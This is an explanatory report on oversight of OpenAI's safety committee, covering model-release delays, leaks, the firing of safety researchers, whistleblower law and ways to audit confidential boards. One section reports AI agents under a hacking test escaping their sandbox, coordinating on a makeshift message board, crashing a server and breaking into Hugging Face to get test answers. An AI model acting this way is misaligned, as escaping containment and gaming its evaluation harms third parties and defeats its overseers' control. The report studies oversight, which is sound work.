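Outsiders know of other delays and reviews, but can seldom tell what the committee contributed to them:

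| Event | What is public | The SSC's role |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the o1 model, September 2024 | OpenAI said the committee had reviewed its safety criteria and test results | Reviewed it |
| Delay of an open-weight model, July 2025 | Altman said it needed more safety testing | Unknown |
| Two delays before May 2026 | Kolter's testimony | Formally requested them |
| Slower development of the Astra model, August 2026 | OpenAI said it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability | Unknown |
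| Two-week pause in training, reported in August 2026 | OpenAI announced it with new security rules | Unknown |
| Release of Astra, September 2026 | The committee had the final say | Didn't block it |

The open-weight model, whose internal settings anyone would have been able to download, might have been one of Kolter's two. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman announced the delay less than a week before the planned launch, and that OpenAI's head of research pointed out that the company couldn't withdraw the model once it was out. A safety committee would have had good reason to ask for more time, but OpenAI's managers had the same reason and may have decided on their own.

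The delay to Astra can't be one of the two, because it came three months after the testimony. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards. If managers were following the framework, the committee had no need to overrule them.

The decision to release Astra would be particularly useful to explain. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had classed Astra as having critical hacking ability before the framework specified safeguards for such a model. The committee may therefore have had to judge Astra under unfinished rules. By publishing its reasons, it could have shown readers which safeguards it insisted on.

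No member of the committee is known to have published a dissent, and OpenAI has not disclosed how members voted on any model. The committee may decide by consensus and seldom take formal votes, but outsiders don't know whether it does.

### Silence after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, trying to find the answers to their test.

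OpenAI had several earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed agents using an improvised message board in late May. In late June staff connected suspicious activity to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing a few days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this beforehand. It may not have, even if nobody hid anything. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July server problem didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They therefore couldn't have briefed the committee on it.

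The committee's legal power may not have covered the problem either. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the power to block releases would not have helped. The committee also oversees model development and has a right to approve safety matters, which might include restarting a dangerous test. But without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether managers needed the committee's approval to resume testing in July.

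After the attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its notice of 21 July that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new security controls. Three days later, while other AI executives were demanding more details, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI also promised to go through the results with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's long account, published on 26 August, doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. It describes clearer rules about who can stop a test or approve restarting one, but doesn't specify whether the committee can do either. OpenAI had cited the committee's oversight to reassure people during the review, but its main public summary didn't explain what that oversight had achieved.

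Kolter had still not commented publicly by 10 September, according to CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), although Astra had come out the week before. A chair has decent reasons to stay quiet during an investigation, since early statements may be wrong and can reveal weaknesses that OpenAI hasn't fixed. These reasons were weaker by September because OpenAI had already published a technical report. Kolter could have said when the committee first learned of the escape and whether it had asked for changes.

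OpenAI introduced new security rules after the attack. It wrote in a blog post that they would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune (2026), though it told reporters that the rules weren't a direct reaction to this attack specifically. The rules suggest that someone at OpenAI took safety seriously enough to accept the extra computing, but they don't show whether the SSC demanded them, improved them, or approved what managers had already chosen.

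### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, added Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The foundation announced that he would also attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He kept his government position but would stay out of the government's work on OpenAI and all model evaluations.

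Christiano's appointment makes the committee somewhat more independent. Until then, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised Delaware a second such director within a year, and Christiano seems to fulfill that promise. California's version instead requires a "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. A new director arguably doesn't count as "current", but California seems unlikely to go to court over that word.

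Christiano was unusually frank for someone joining an oversight body. He estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Outsiders can now compare one member's public views with the models the committee lets OpenAI release.

Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took these issues. This is useful, but readers can't check it, so by his own standard of "externally verifiable behavior and results" it should carry little weight.

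### Has the committee ever overruled management?

When OpenAI's restructuring went through in October 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of the company "illusory" and said he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is a partial answer to this criticism. He was specific about the number of formal requests, and he testified under oath in a case where Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

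Management's lack of pushback against the requested delays has several possible explanations. Managers may have wanted to release both models on schedule but agreed to wait because they knew the committee could stop them. They may have had doubts of their own and welcomed the extra time. Or the committee may ask only for delays it expects managers to accept.

Outsiders cannot establish that the committee has overruled managers without knowing what the managers recommended before it intervened. The clearest case would be the committee stopping a model that had met all of OpenAI's own risk thresholds, which it has explicit authority to do. No such case is public. OpenAI could disclose any such case by giving the date, management's recommendation, the committee's decision and the length of the delay, without repeating anything a member said.

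OpenAI's first yearly report on its mission would be an obvious place to publish these facts. It was due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain asked for it to cover when and how the committee had used its authority. Outside assessors can't easily provide this information, because the groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are there to evaluate models, safeguards and monitoring. They might find that a safeguard works, but that wouldn't show whether managers had wanted to release the model without it.

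## What happens when leaks, whistleblowers or courts expose private discussions?

A leak can leave an oversight body worse informed, because managers who fear another leak share less with the body, but it can also be the only way the body finds out what managers kept from it. California law gives safety staff fairly good protection if they take a serious concern to a manager or regulator, but little or none if they take it to an outside trustee, a safety group or the press. Courts can expose far more than most leakers do, though usually years after the decision.

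### How fear of leaks keeps a body uninformed

Leak risk includes both the chance that confidential material reaches outsiders without permission and the effect of that chance on what people share. This effect can reinforce itself. If a newspaper publishes details of an unreleased model and managers don't know who talked, they may show sensitive papers to fewer people. A committee of part-time directors is easy to exclude because its members may not know what they haven't been shown.

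The committee now gets summaries instead of test results, so it asks weaker questions. Employees who reported a danger see nothing happen and decide the committee is useless. Some become more willing to talk to a journalist, and if one does, managers restrict the committee's papers further.

A small rise in the perceived risk of leaks can lead managers to stop sharing documents with a committee, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose managers gain 1 unit from the committee's advice on a document and would lose 10 if it leaked. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 10%. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the document, the chance of a leak with *n* readers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which stays below 10% for up to ten readers. If a leak elsewhere makes managers raise their estimate to 2% per reader, the limit drops to five. At 3% it drops to three,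 so managers would no longer share the document with a five-member committee.

The loop is partly self-limiting, because a leaker is easier to identify when only three people have read the document. Managers may also use leaks as an excuse to withhold information from the committee. If they don't value its advice, they have no reason to share anything with it, however trustworthy its members are. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are at an AI company.

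Leaks are a real danger, though. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. Officials said the engineer was trying to record conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Hunting for the source of a leak can do more damage than the leak. In 2006 investigators working for the computer maker Hewlett-Packard obtained private phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. They found the director who had talked to a reporter, but another director quit in protest, and the chair, who had authorised the search, had to step down after the investigators' methods became public.

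### When a leak tells a body what managers didn't

Meta's Oversight Board learned from leaked documents how large the cross-check programme was, after failing to find out by questioning the company. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack may be a similar case. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman from 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. They wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

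The lawmakers cited The New York Times for this exchange. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the warnings. Outsiders don't know whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had heard about them. If it hadn't, its members would have learned from a newspaper that staff had predicted the kind of failure the committee was supposed to guard against.

People outside the company have also disclosed incidents before OpenAI did. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but didn't disclose it until independent researchers did.

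Still, a press leak is a poor way for a committee to get information. The leaker chooses what to reveal, the journalist may misunderstand it, and committee members can't ask the source what happened next. The article may also include details that help an attacker or a competitor.

A message sent directly to a member avoids most of these problems. In 2023 OpenAI's outside directors got much of their evidence about Altman this way, from Mira Murati's screenshots and Ilya Sutskever's memo. Managers may dislike both leaks and direct messages because both go around them, but a message to a director keeps the information inside the organisation. If a company punishes employees as harshly for telling a director as for telling a reporter, they have less reason to choose the director.

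### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told reporters that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI didn't say what the information was.

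A later Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), gave more detail. In September, The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

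OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin reports that OpenAI found their chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. That setting is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because people also use it for ordinary privacy. Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's own directors in a disappearing email in 2023.

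The three researchers answered in their open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies and in posts on social media. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI gave Korbak and Wang different reasons for dismissing them. Korbak's explanation involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

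| Researcher | Reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this aloud, not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked |
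| Balesni | He believes he talked too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

Wang had also opened a sensitive email. Korbak and colleagues write that she did so by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several clear violations. It didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

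The researchers deny being the source of The Information's article. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor. The argument is plausible but covers only one leak. Constantin reports that they also deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Both sides could be describing the same conduct. Balesni shared documents with outsiders after removing what he considered sensitive, so the dispute may partly be about who decides when an edited document stops being confidential. The researchers' main defence is that they acted "within the working norms of the time". If colleagues routinely did the same, OpenAI could still be right that the researchers broke a rule, because a written policy may have forbidden the practice even though nobody enforced it.

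The allegation that matters most to an oversight body is also the vaguest, consisting of rumours about "a shared board-level memo". The researchers write that nobody at OpenAI ever raised these rumours with them, and they believe the rumours rest on a mistake. Directors would have good reason to put less in writing if someone did pass a board document to outsiders, but even a false rumour may make managers more wary of writing frankly to the board. OpenAI could have reduced this harm by asking the three researchers about the memo before dismissing them.

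Balesni's work also shows how unclear the limits on contact with outsiders were. According to the letter, he was discussing commitments between AI companies "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives. If so, some directors knew about at least part of his outside contact and could help establish what he had permission to do.

In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who talked to oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but nobody outside the dispute has published a finding that supports or refutes that description.

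The SSC could ask an independent lawyer to compare the messages with the policies and find out how OpenAI treated other people who did the same. It could then publish the conclusion without the technical details.

### OpenAI's 2024 dismissals and exit agreements

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on ways to control very advanced AI, and Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it wasn't clear what the two were supposed to have leaked, according to Silicon UK.

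Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for comments. He told an interviewer in June 2024 that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

He also said he wrote a memo about weak security at OpenAI and gave it to some board members after a security incident. By his account, the company formally warned him for this and later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised with the board led to his departure.

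Punishing Aschenbrenner for his security memo to directors would be more serious than punishing him for sharing the brainstorming document. Sharing a document with outsiders without the company's permission is a leak, but directors need the information in a security memo to supervise the company. If employees believe that OpenAI punished him for the memo, they will be more reluctant to write to directors, even if the belief is wrong.

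In both years OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information and published little evidence, while the researchers described ordinary work with outside experts. OpenAI may be too quick to suspect safety staff, or safety staff, who often work with outsiders, may share more than they should.

The exit agreements that put departing OpenAI employees' shares at risk also required them to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. After journalists published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from the promise, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

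Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects information, a non-disparagement agreement can forbid a former employee from criticising a company on the basis of public facts. None of the usual reasons for secrecy supports this restriction. It also deprives directors of frank accounts from former employees, who have less to fear from managers than current staff do.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements could also discourage people from going to regulators. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. Ending the exit terms didn't address this, and former employees still can't disclose the company's confidential information.

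### Who may lawfully tell whom?

Whistleblower laws usually protect only certain people who disclose certain kinds of information to certain recipients. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

Such an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee may then report the problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct it.

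The company may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. In court, the employee must first show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons.

SB 53 also gives directors a source of information that doesn't depend on one manager's goodwill. Large AI companies must give safety staff an anonymous way to report problems, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses.

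Other California employees have more general protection when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or inside their company. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that disclosures to private third parties or the press are not protected. He also said that disclosures to outside safety groups "probably shouldn't be" protected, but reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers.

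Federal law has similar gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who tell a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor about suspected fraud against shareholders. This will matter at Anthropic once its shares trade publicly, for instance if an employee thinks the company has misled investors about a dangerous model. Another federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

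Senators from both parties introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, violations of federal law, or security failures that could let someone steal the technology. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with the power to act.

European Union law protects more people, and in some cases it protects those who go to the press. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, including non-executives. They can report internally or directly to an authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office.

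Someone may go public if an authority has not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority probably wouldn't deal with it properly. A researcher employed in San Francisco probably couldn't use these rules to challenge a dismissal there, even if the model is on sale in Europe.

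| Recipient | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with power to act | Protected | Would be protected | Protected |
| Company's directors | Probably protected; quarterly reports also reach them | Probably, if they have power to act | Protected through the internal channel |
| Outside trustee or advisory council | Not named | Not named | Only if part of a reporting channel |
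| Regulator | California's attorney general and federal authorities | Federal agencies and Congress | Protected |
| Outside safety group | Not protected | Not protected | Not named |
| Press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected under strict conditions |

SB 53 therefore doesn't clearly cover some AI oversight bodies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects directors, but its trustees don't manage employees, so the law might not protect an employee who wrote to one. The quarterly reports go to directors, not trustees, although the trustees could ask for copies. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit, not the company that employs most of the staff. But Zico Kolter is entitled to receive what the company's directors regularly receive, so the reports should reach him.

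A company can close this gap without a new law by naming the members of its oversight body as people to whom staff may report safety concerns, and by promising not to punish anyone who does so in good faith. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Rules on how employees may contact the SSC would be easier to write, since its members already have a duty to protect what they learn.

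Bullock's doubt about protecting disclosures to outside groups is reasonable. An employee could give valuable model designs to a group with poor security, or to a competitor posing as a safety group. But a regulator may lack the staff or expertise to understand a warning in time. The EU's approach is a sensible compromise because it requires people to try an authority first in most cases, but lets them go public if that fails.

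### What directors may repeat

Directors have much less freedom to speak than their power might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where a director's duty of loyalty includes keeping the company's information confidential. A director who gives board papers to a reporter can be sued, and the other directors may move sensitive work to a committee without that director. SB 53 protects employees, so it doesn't help an outside director such as Paul Christiano.

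Delaware courts generally let a stockholder see what a director sees if everyone understands that the director sits on the board as that stockholder's representative. It isn't clear that this applies to the LTBT, because its trustees elect directors to serve Anthropic and its public purpose, not to report back to the trustees. The trustees and directors would therefore benefit from agreeing in writing on what the directors may share.

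The duty of confidentiality makes directors more willing to accept detailed minutes. But if they think a colleague is leaking, they may ask the secretary to record only the decision, or settle the matter by phone before the meeting.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of getting legal advice. It doesn't cover a business discussion just because a lawyer is in the room. A board that asks a lawyer whether the law allows it to release a model can usually keep the answer private, but privilege probably doesn't protect the board's later debate about whether the model is safe enough.

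Attorney-client privilege over a company's legal advice belongs to the company, not to individual directors. People who take control of a company therefore usually gain the right to waive or keep its privilege. After the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the directors who had lost their seats couldn't defend themselves by publishing the legal advice the board had received, because the new board controlled that decision.

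Directors can generally see legal advice given to their own board, even if the advice concerns them. A board considering whether to dismiss a chief executive who is also a director should therefore openly set up a separate committee with its own lawyer. This better protects the advice from disclosure to the chief executive, but it also warns the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors wanted to avoid.

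Minutes usually record that a lawyer gave advice on a subject and put the advice itself in a separate section that the company can black out. This works well if the company marks only genuine legal advice as privileged. If it invites a lawyer to every safety discussion and marks everything as privileged, it may lose the protection in court and will have made its own records harder to use.

### How stockholders get board records

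Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets stockholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct. They need some credible evidence that something went wrong, but they don't have to prove it first. Before 2025, courts could order a company to hand over directors' emails and messages if its formal records weren't enough.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right. A stockholder can now normally get only a fixed list of records, including board and committee minutes, materials the board received in connection with its actions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The stockholder must describe the purpose of the request and the records sought in reasonable detail, and the company can require the stockholder to keep the records confidential.

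Courts can still order a company to produce more in two situations. If the company has no minutes, a judge can order an equivalent, which might mean emails. A judge can also order other specific records if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are essential.

The 2025 change gives companies a good reason to keep proper minutes, because a clear formal record makes it harder for stockholders to get directors' private messages. It also gives directors a reason to argue about sensitive matters in private messages, which stockholders will now seldom see.

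Missing minutes can also hurt directors. In 2015 people who ate ice cream from the American company Blue Bell fell ill with listeria, and three died. A stockholder used section 220 to get the board's records, which showed no sign of regular discussions about food safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors to proceed, partly because of that absence. Directors of an AI company should expect a court to look for written evidence that they discussed dangerous models.

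Section 220 applies unevenly to AI oversight bodies. OpenAI's SSC is part of a nonprofit, which has no stockholders to inspect its minutes. The LTBT is a stockholder because it holds Anthropic's Class T stock. Unless it has given up the right, it could perhaps ask a court to order inspection if the company refused it information. Directors, including those the trust elects, have a separate and broader right to inspect records related to their work.

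### What lawsuits, subpoenas and filings can force out

Discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, gives access to much more than section 220 does. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails, texts and drafts, and question witnesses under oath. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI revealed Sutskever's memo and Murati's texts with Altman, which OpenAI had not published.

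But discovery is a poor routine check on an oversight body. It requires someone with a legal claim and enough money to pursue it, and that person's interests shape which questions get asked. Judges can keep trade secrets and dangerous details sealed. Most cases settle before trial, so the public may never see the evidence. In OpenAI's case, the evidence came about two years too late to affect who ran the company.

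People who expect a lawsuit must keep relevant messages, even if their app is set to delete them automatically. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in a case brought by Epic Games. A safety committee that holds its discussions on Signal with disappearing messages therefore has little protection once a lawsuit is likely, and the deletion may look worse than the messages would have.

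Discovery also encourages people to write minutes that a hostile lawyer couldn't easily quote. Secretaries tend to leave out who said what, and many companies throw away rough notes once directors have approved the final version. Discarding the notes is lawful if nobody expects a legal case. These sparse records support the candour effect, but later readers can't tell whether a member gave a serious warning or asked a routine question.

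Regulators can investigate without waiting for a private lawsuit. Nolan reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of an inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. Such a subpoena could cover what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack. The committee might then have to answer hard questions while its discussions stayed private.

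Companies that sell shares to the public must also file certain disclosures on a schedule. Anthropic published its trust agreement because of such a filing. A listed company must usually report within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices. The company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director sent about it, and the director can dispute the company's version.

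The advisers who resigned from Axon's ethics board in 2022 weren't directors, so this rule didn't apply to them, although Axon was a listed company. It wouldn't automatically apply to an LTBT trustee either. Anthropic could promise to publish a departing trustee's reasons in the same way, which would let trustees warn the public lawfully and without leaking.

A company also risks liability under securities law if what it tells investors conflicts with what its board has been told. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+. Staff warned executives in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. After The Wall Street Journal reported on the memo, shareholders sued. An appeals court let part of the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet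 later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

Keeping bad news out of board papers in response to such cases would leave a company's directors ignorant and might expose them to the kind of claim Blue Bell's directors faced. It is safer for a safety committee to record which evidence it read, what it asked managers to do, what it decided and why. The minutes don't need to attribute each remark to a member, but they should record a formal dissent if the dissenting member asks.

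## How can outsiders check a body without hearing its discussions?

Outsiders can check a good deal about an oversight body by reading its rules, comparing its decisions with what the company then did, and using the findings of an auditor who has seen the confidential papers. But the company usually controls what goes into the record and who may see it, so how well each method works depends on the rules that limit that control.

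The literature on designing such bodies is useful mainly as a checklist. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the choices a company faces, such as who appoints members, how they vote and whether the company must follow their decisions. It draws on existing boards and known failures, but doesn't test whether any design reduces risk.

### Charters and removal rules

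A published charter shows what a body may do and who can stop it. The rules on removing members deserve the closest reading, because a veto has little force if the company can dismiss the members who use it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and that no member lose a seat over the substance of a decision.

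A company can follow that advice and still get rid of critics by giving members short terms and not reappointing the critics. It can also put the important limits on the body in a second document. The agreement giving stockholders the power to override Anthropic's trustees went unpublished for three years. A charter should therefore list every other document that can limit the body, and the company should publish each amendment with its date.

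Routine clauses about meetings matter too. If a five-member body needs four members present to decide anything, any two can block a decision by staying away. Schuett and colleagues warn that high voting thresholds can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board that meets only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency.

They also suggest that the company's directors could overturn a decision only with the same voting majority that the ethics board had reached. With five board members and seven directors, it would take five directors to overturn a 3–2 decision, six to overturn a 4–1 decision, and all seven to overturn a unanimous one. Each dissent would make the decision easier to overturn, so a member with doubts would have a reason to vote with the majority anyway. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem.

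### A log of questions and decisions

A log lists each question referred to the body, the date, any information the body requested but didn't receive, and its decision. It shows whether the company consults the body. At Axon, a public log would have shown that the company never asked its ethics board about drones in schools, without anyone having to resign to reveal it.

Outsiders can compare the log with things they can see. If a company has released ten models and its log shows eight reviews, it needs to explain why two reviews are missing. This check doesn't work for models the company never releases. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders had no public launch to check against a log.

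A company can game a referral log most easily by not referring difficult questions to the body. It can also pad the log with trivial questions, describe everything as "a product matter", or refer a question after managers have decided it. Recording the date of each referral helps with late referrals, and having the body's own secretary keep the log also helps.

Numbering the log's entries would also help, because readers could at least see the total even if some descriptions were blacked out. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six detailed reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models over the previous six months. These reports are useful, but readers also need to know how many incidents the company looked into and didn't report.

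### Reasons, dissents and delayed minutes

A body can publish the reasons for its decisions without publishing its discussions, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Published reasons show which arguments the body is willing to defend, but they don't prove that those arguments persuaded its members. For example, a body could approve a model because a big customer is waiting for it, then cite the quality of the safeguards as its reason.

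A committee's stated reasons are more often vague than dishonest. "The benefits outweighed the risks" could be written about any release. Reasons are much easier to check if they include the best evidence against the decision and what would have changed it. If a committee writes that it would have refused a model that scored above a certain limit on a hacking test, outsiders can see whether it applies the same limit next time.

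Publishing dissents without names lets outsiders see that a case was close and what the losing side thought. In a small body, though, the dissenters may not stay anonymous for long. If a committee of five publishes the same lone objection in six cases, and the objections stop when one member leaves, most readers will guess that member wrote them.

Delayed minutes tell outsiders more, but their usefulness depends on the length of the delay. The Federal Reserve's five years would cover many generations of AI models, so the minutes would be more useful for judging members than for correcting a decision. A one-year delay would make them more useful, but members might still be seeking reappointment when they were published. A body could publish minutes once everyone who attended has left, with an upper limit of perhaps three years so that one long-serving member can't hold up publication. None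 of these delays protects members from the company if its managers read the minutes immediately.

Minutes are easy to sanitise, and members can settle the real argument before the meeting. Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week and doesn't publish them, but has sometimes let reporters into meetings. A reporter can describe how carefully members prepared, which minutes rarely show. But the body chooses which meetings the reporter sees, and members may behave differently when a reporter is present.

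### A notice when managers overrule the body

A company could promise to publish a notice, within a few days, whenever its managers go against the body's advice or decision. This is probably the easiest way to give an advisory body influence. Managers could still ignore its advice, but they would have to do so publicly and give a reason.

Such a notice proves that a disagreement took place, but outsiders can conclude much less from a lack of notices. Managers may have agreed with the body, or they may have persuaded it to soften its advice before making it official. They can also accept a recommendation "in part" and do very little, as Meta's responses to its Oversight Board show.

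Two rules would make the promise harder to evade. The body should have the right to publish the notice if the company doesn't, and managers should write down what they want to do before the body reviews it. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether a delay was the committee's idea or the managers', which is the problem with the two delays Zico Kolter described in court.

Under the second rule, managers who know that their first proposal will go on record may submit only what they expect the body to approve. That may be fine if it makes the proposals safer, but outsiders would then see fewer signs of the body's influence.

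### A sealed record with a public fingerprint

A body can also keep its records private for now and still prove that it hasn't rewritten them. It does this with a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

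After a meeting, the secretary picks a long random number *r* and publishes the fingerprint *h* = H(*r*, *m*), where *m* is the record of the meeting and H is the hash function. Years later, the body releases *r* and *m*. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches *h*.

The random number is needed because some records are easy to guess. Five members voting yes or no can vote in only 2⁵ = 32 ways. Without *r*, an outsider could compute the fingerprints of all 32 and see which one the body had published. With a 256-bit random number, there are far too many possibilities to try.

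The method dates back at least to 1991, when Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a way to time-stamp digital documents. In 1995, a company called Surety began printing digital fingerprints in the classified pages of The New York Times, where nobody could change them without being noticed.

A matching fingerprint proves that the record existed by a certain date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was accurate or complete when it was sealed. A dishonest body could seal both a flattering version and a frank one, then open whichever suited it. It could also open neither and claim to have lost the random number.

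The first trick is harder if the body publishes exactly one numbered fingerprint per meeting. Each new fingerprint can also include the previous one, so that *h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁, *r*ₖ, *m*ₖ), and nobody can later add or remove a meeting. The body can leave a copy of its records with an outside law firm, so that it can't avoid disclosure by losing its own. If it seals the vote, the reasons and the notes separately, it can open the vote after a year and keep the notes sealed.

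Researchers have broken some older hash functions, so a cautious body might publish fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions. A fingerprint doesn't show whether a secret finding is true. If the body wants to announce a security problem without revealing the details, it could have a competent authority examine the evidence and confirm that the problem is real.

### What a confidential auditor can prove

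A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that gets confidential access to report on a company's conduct. Unlike the other methods, an audit can compare the public account with the private record.

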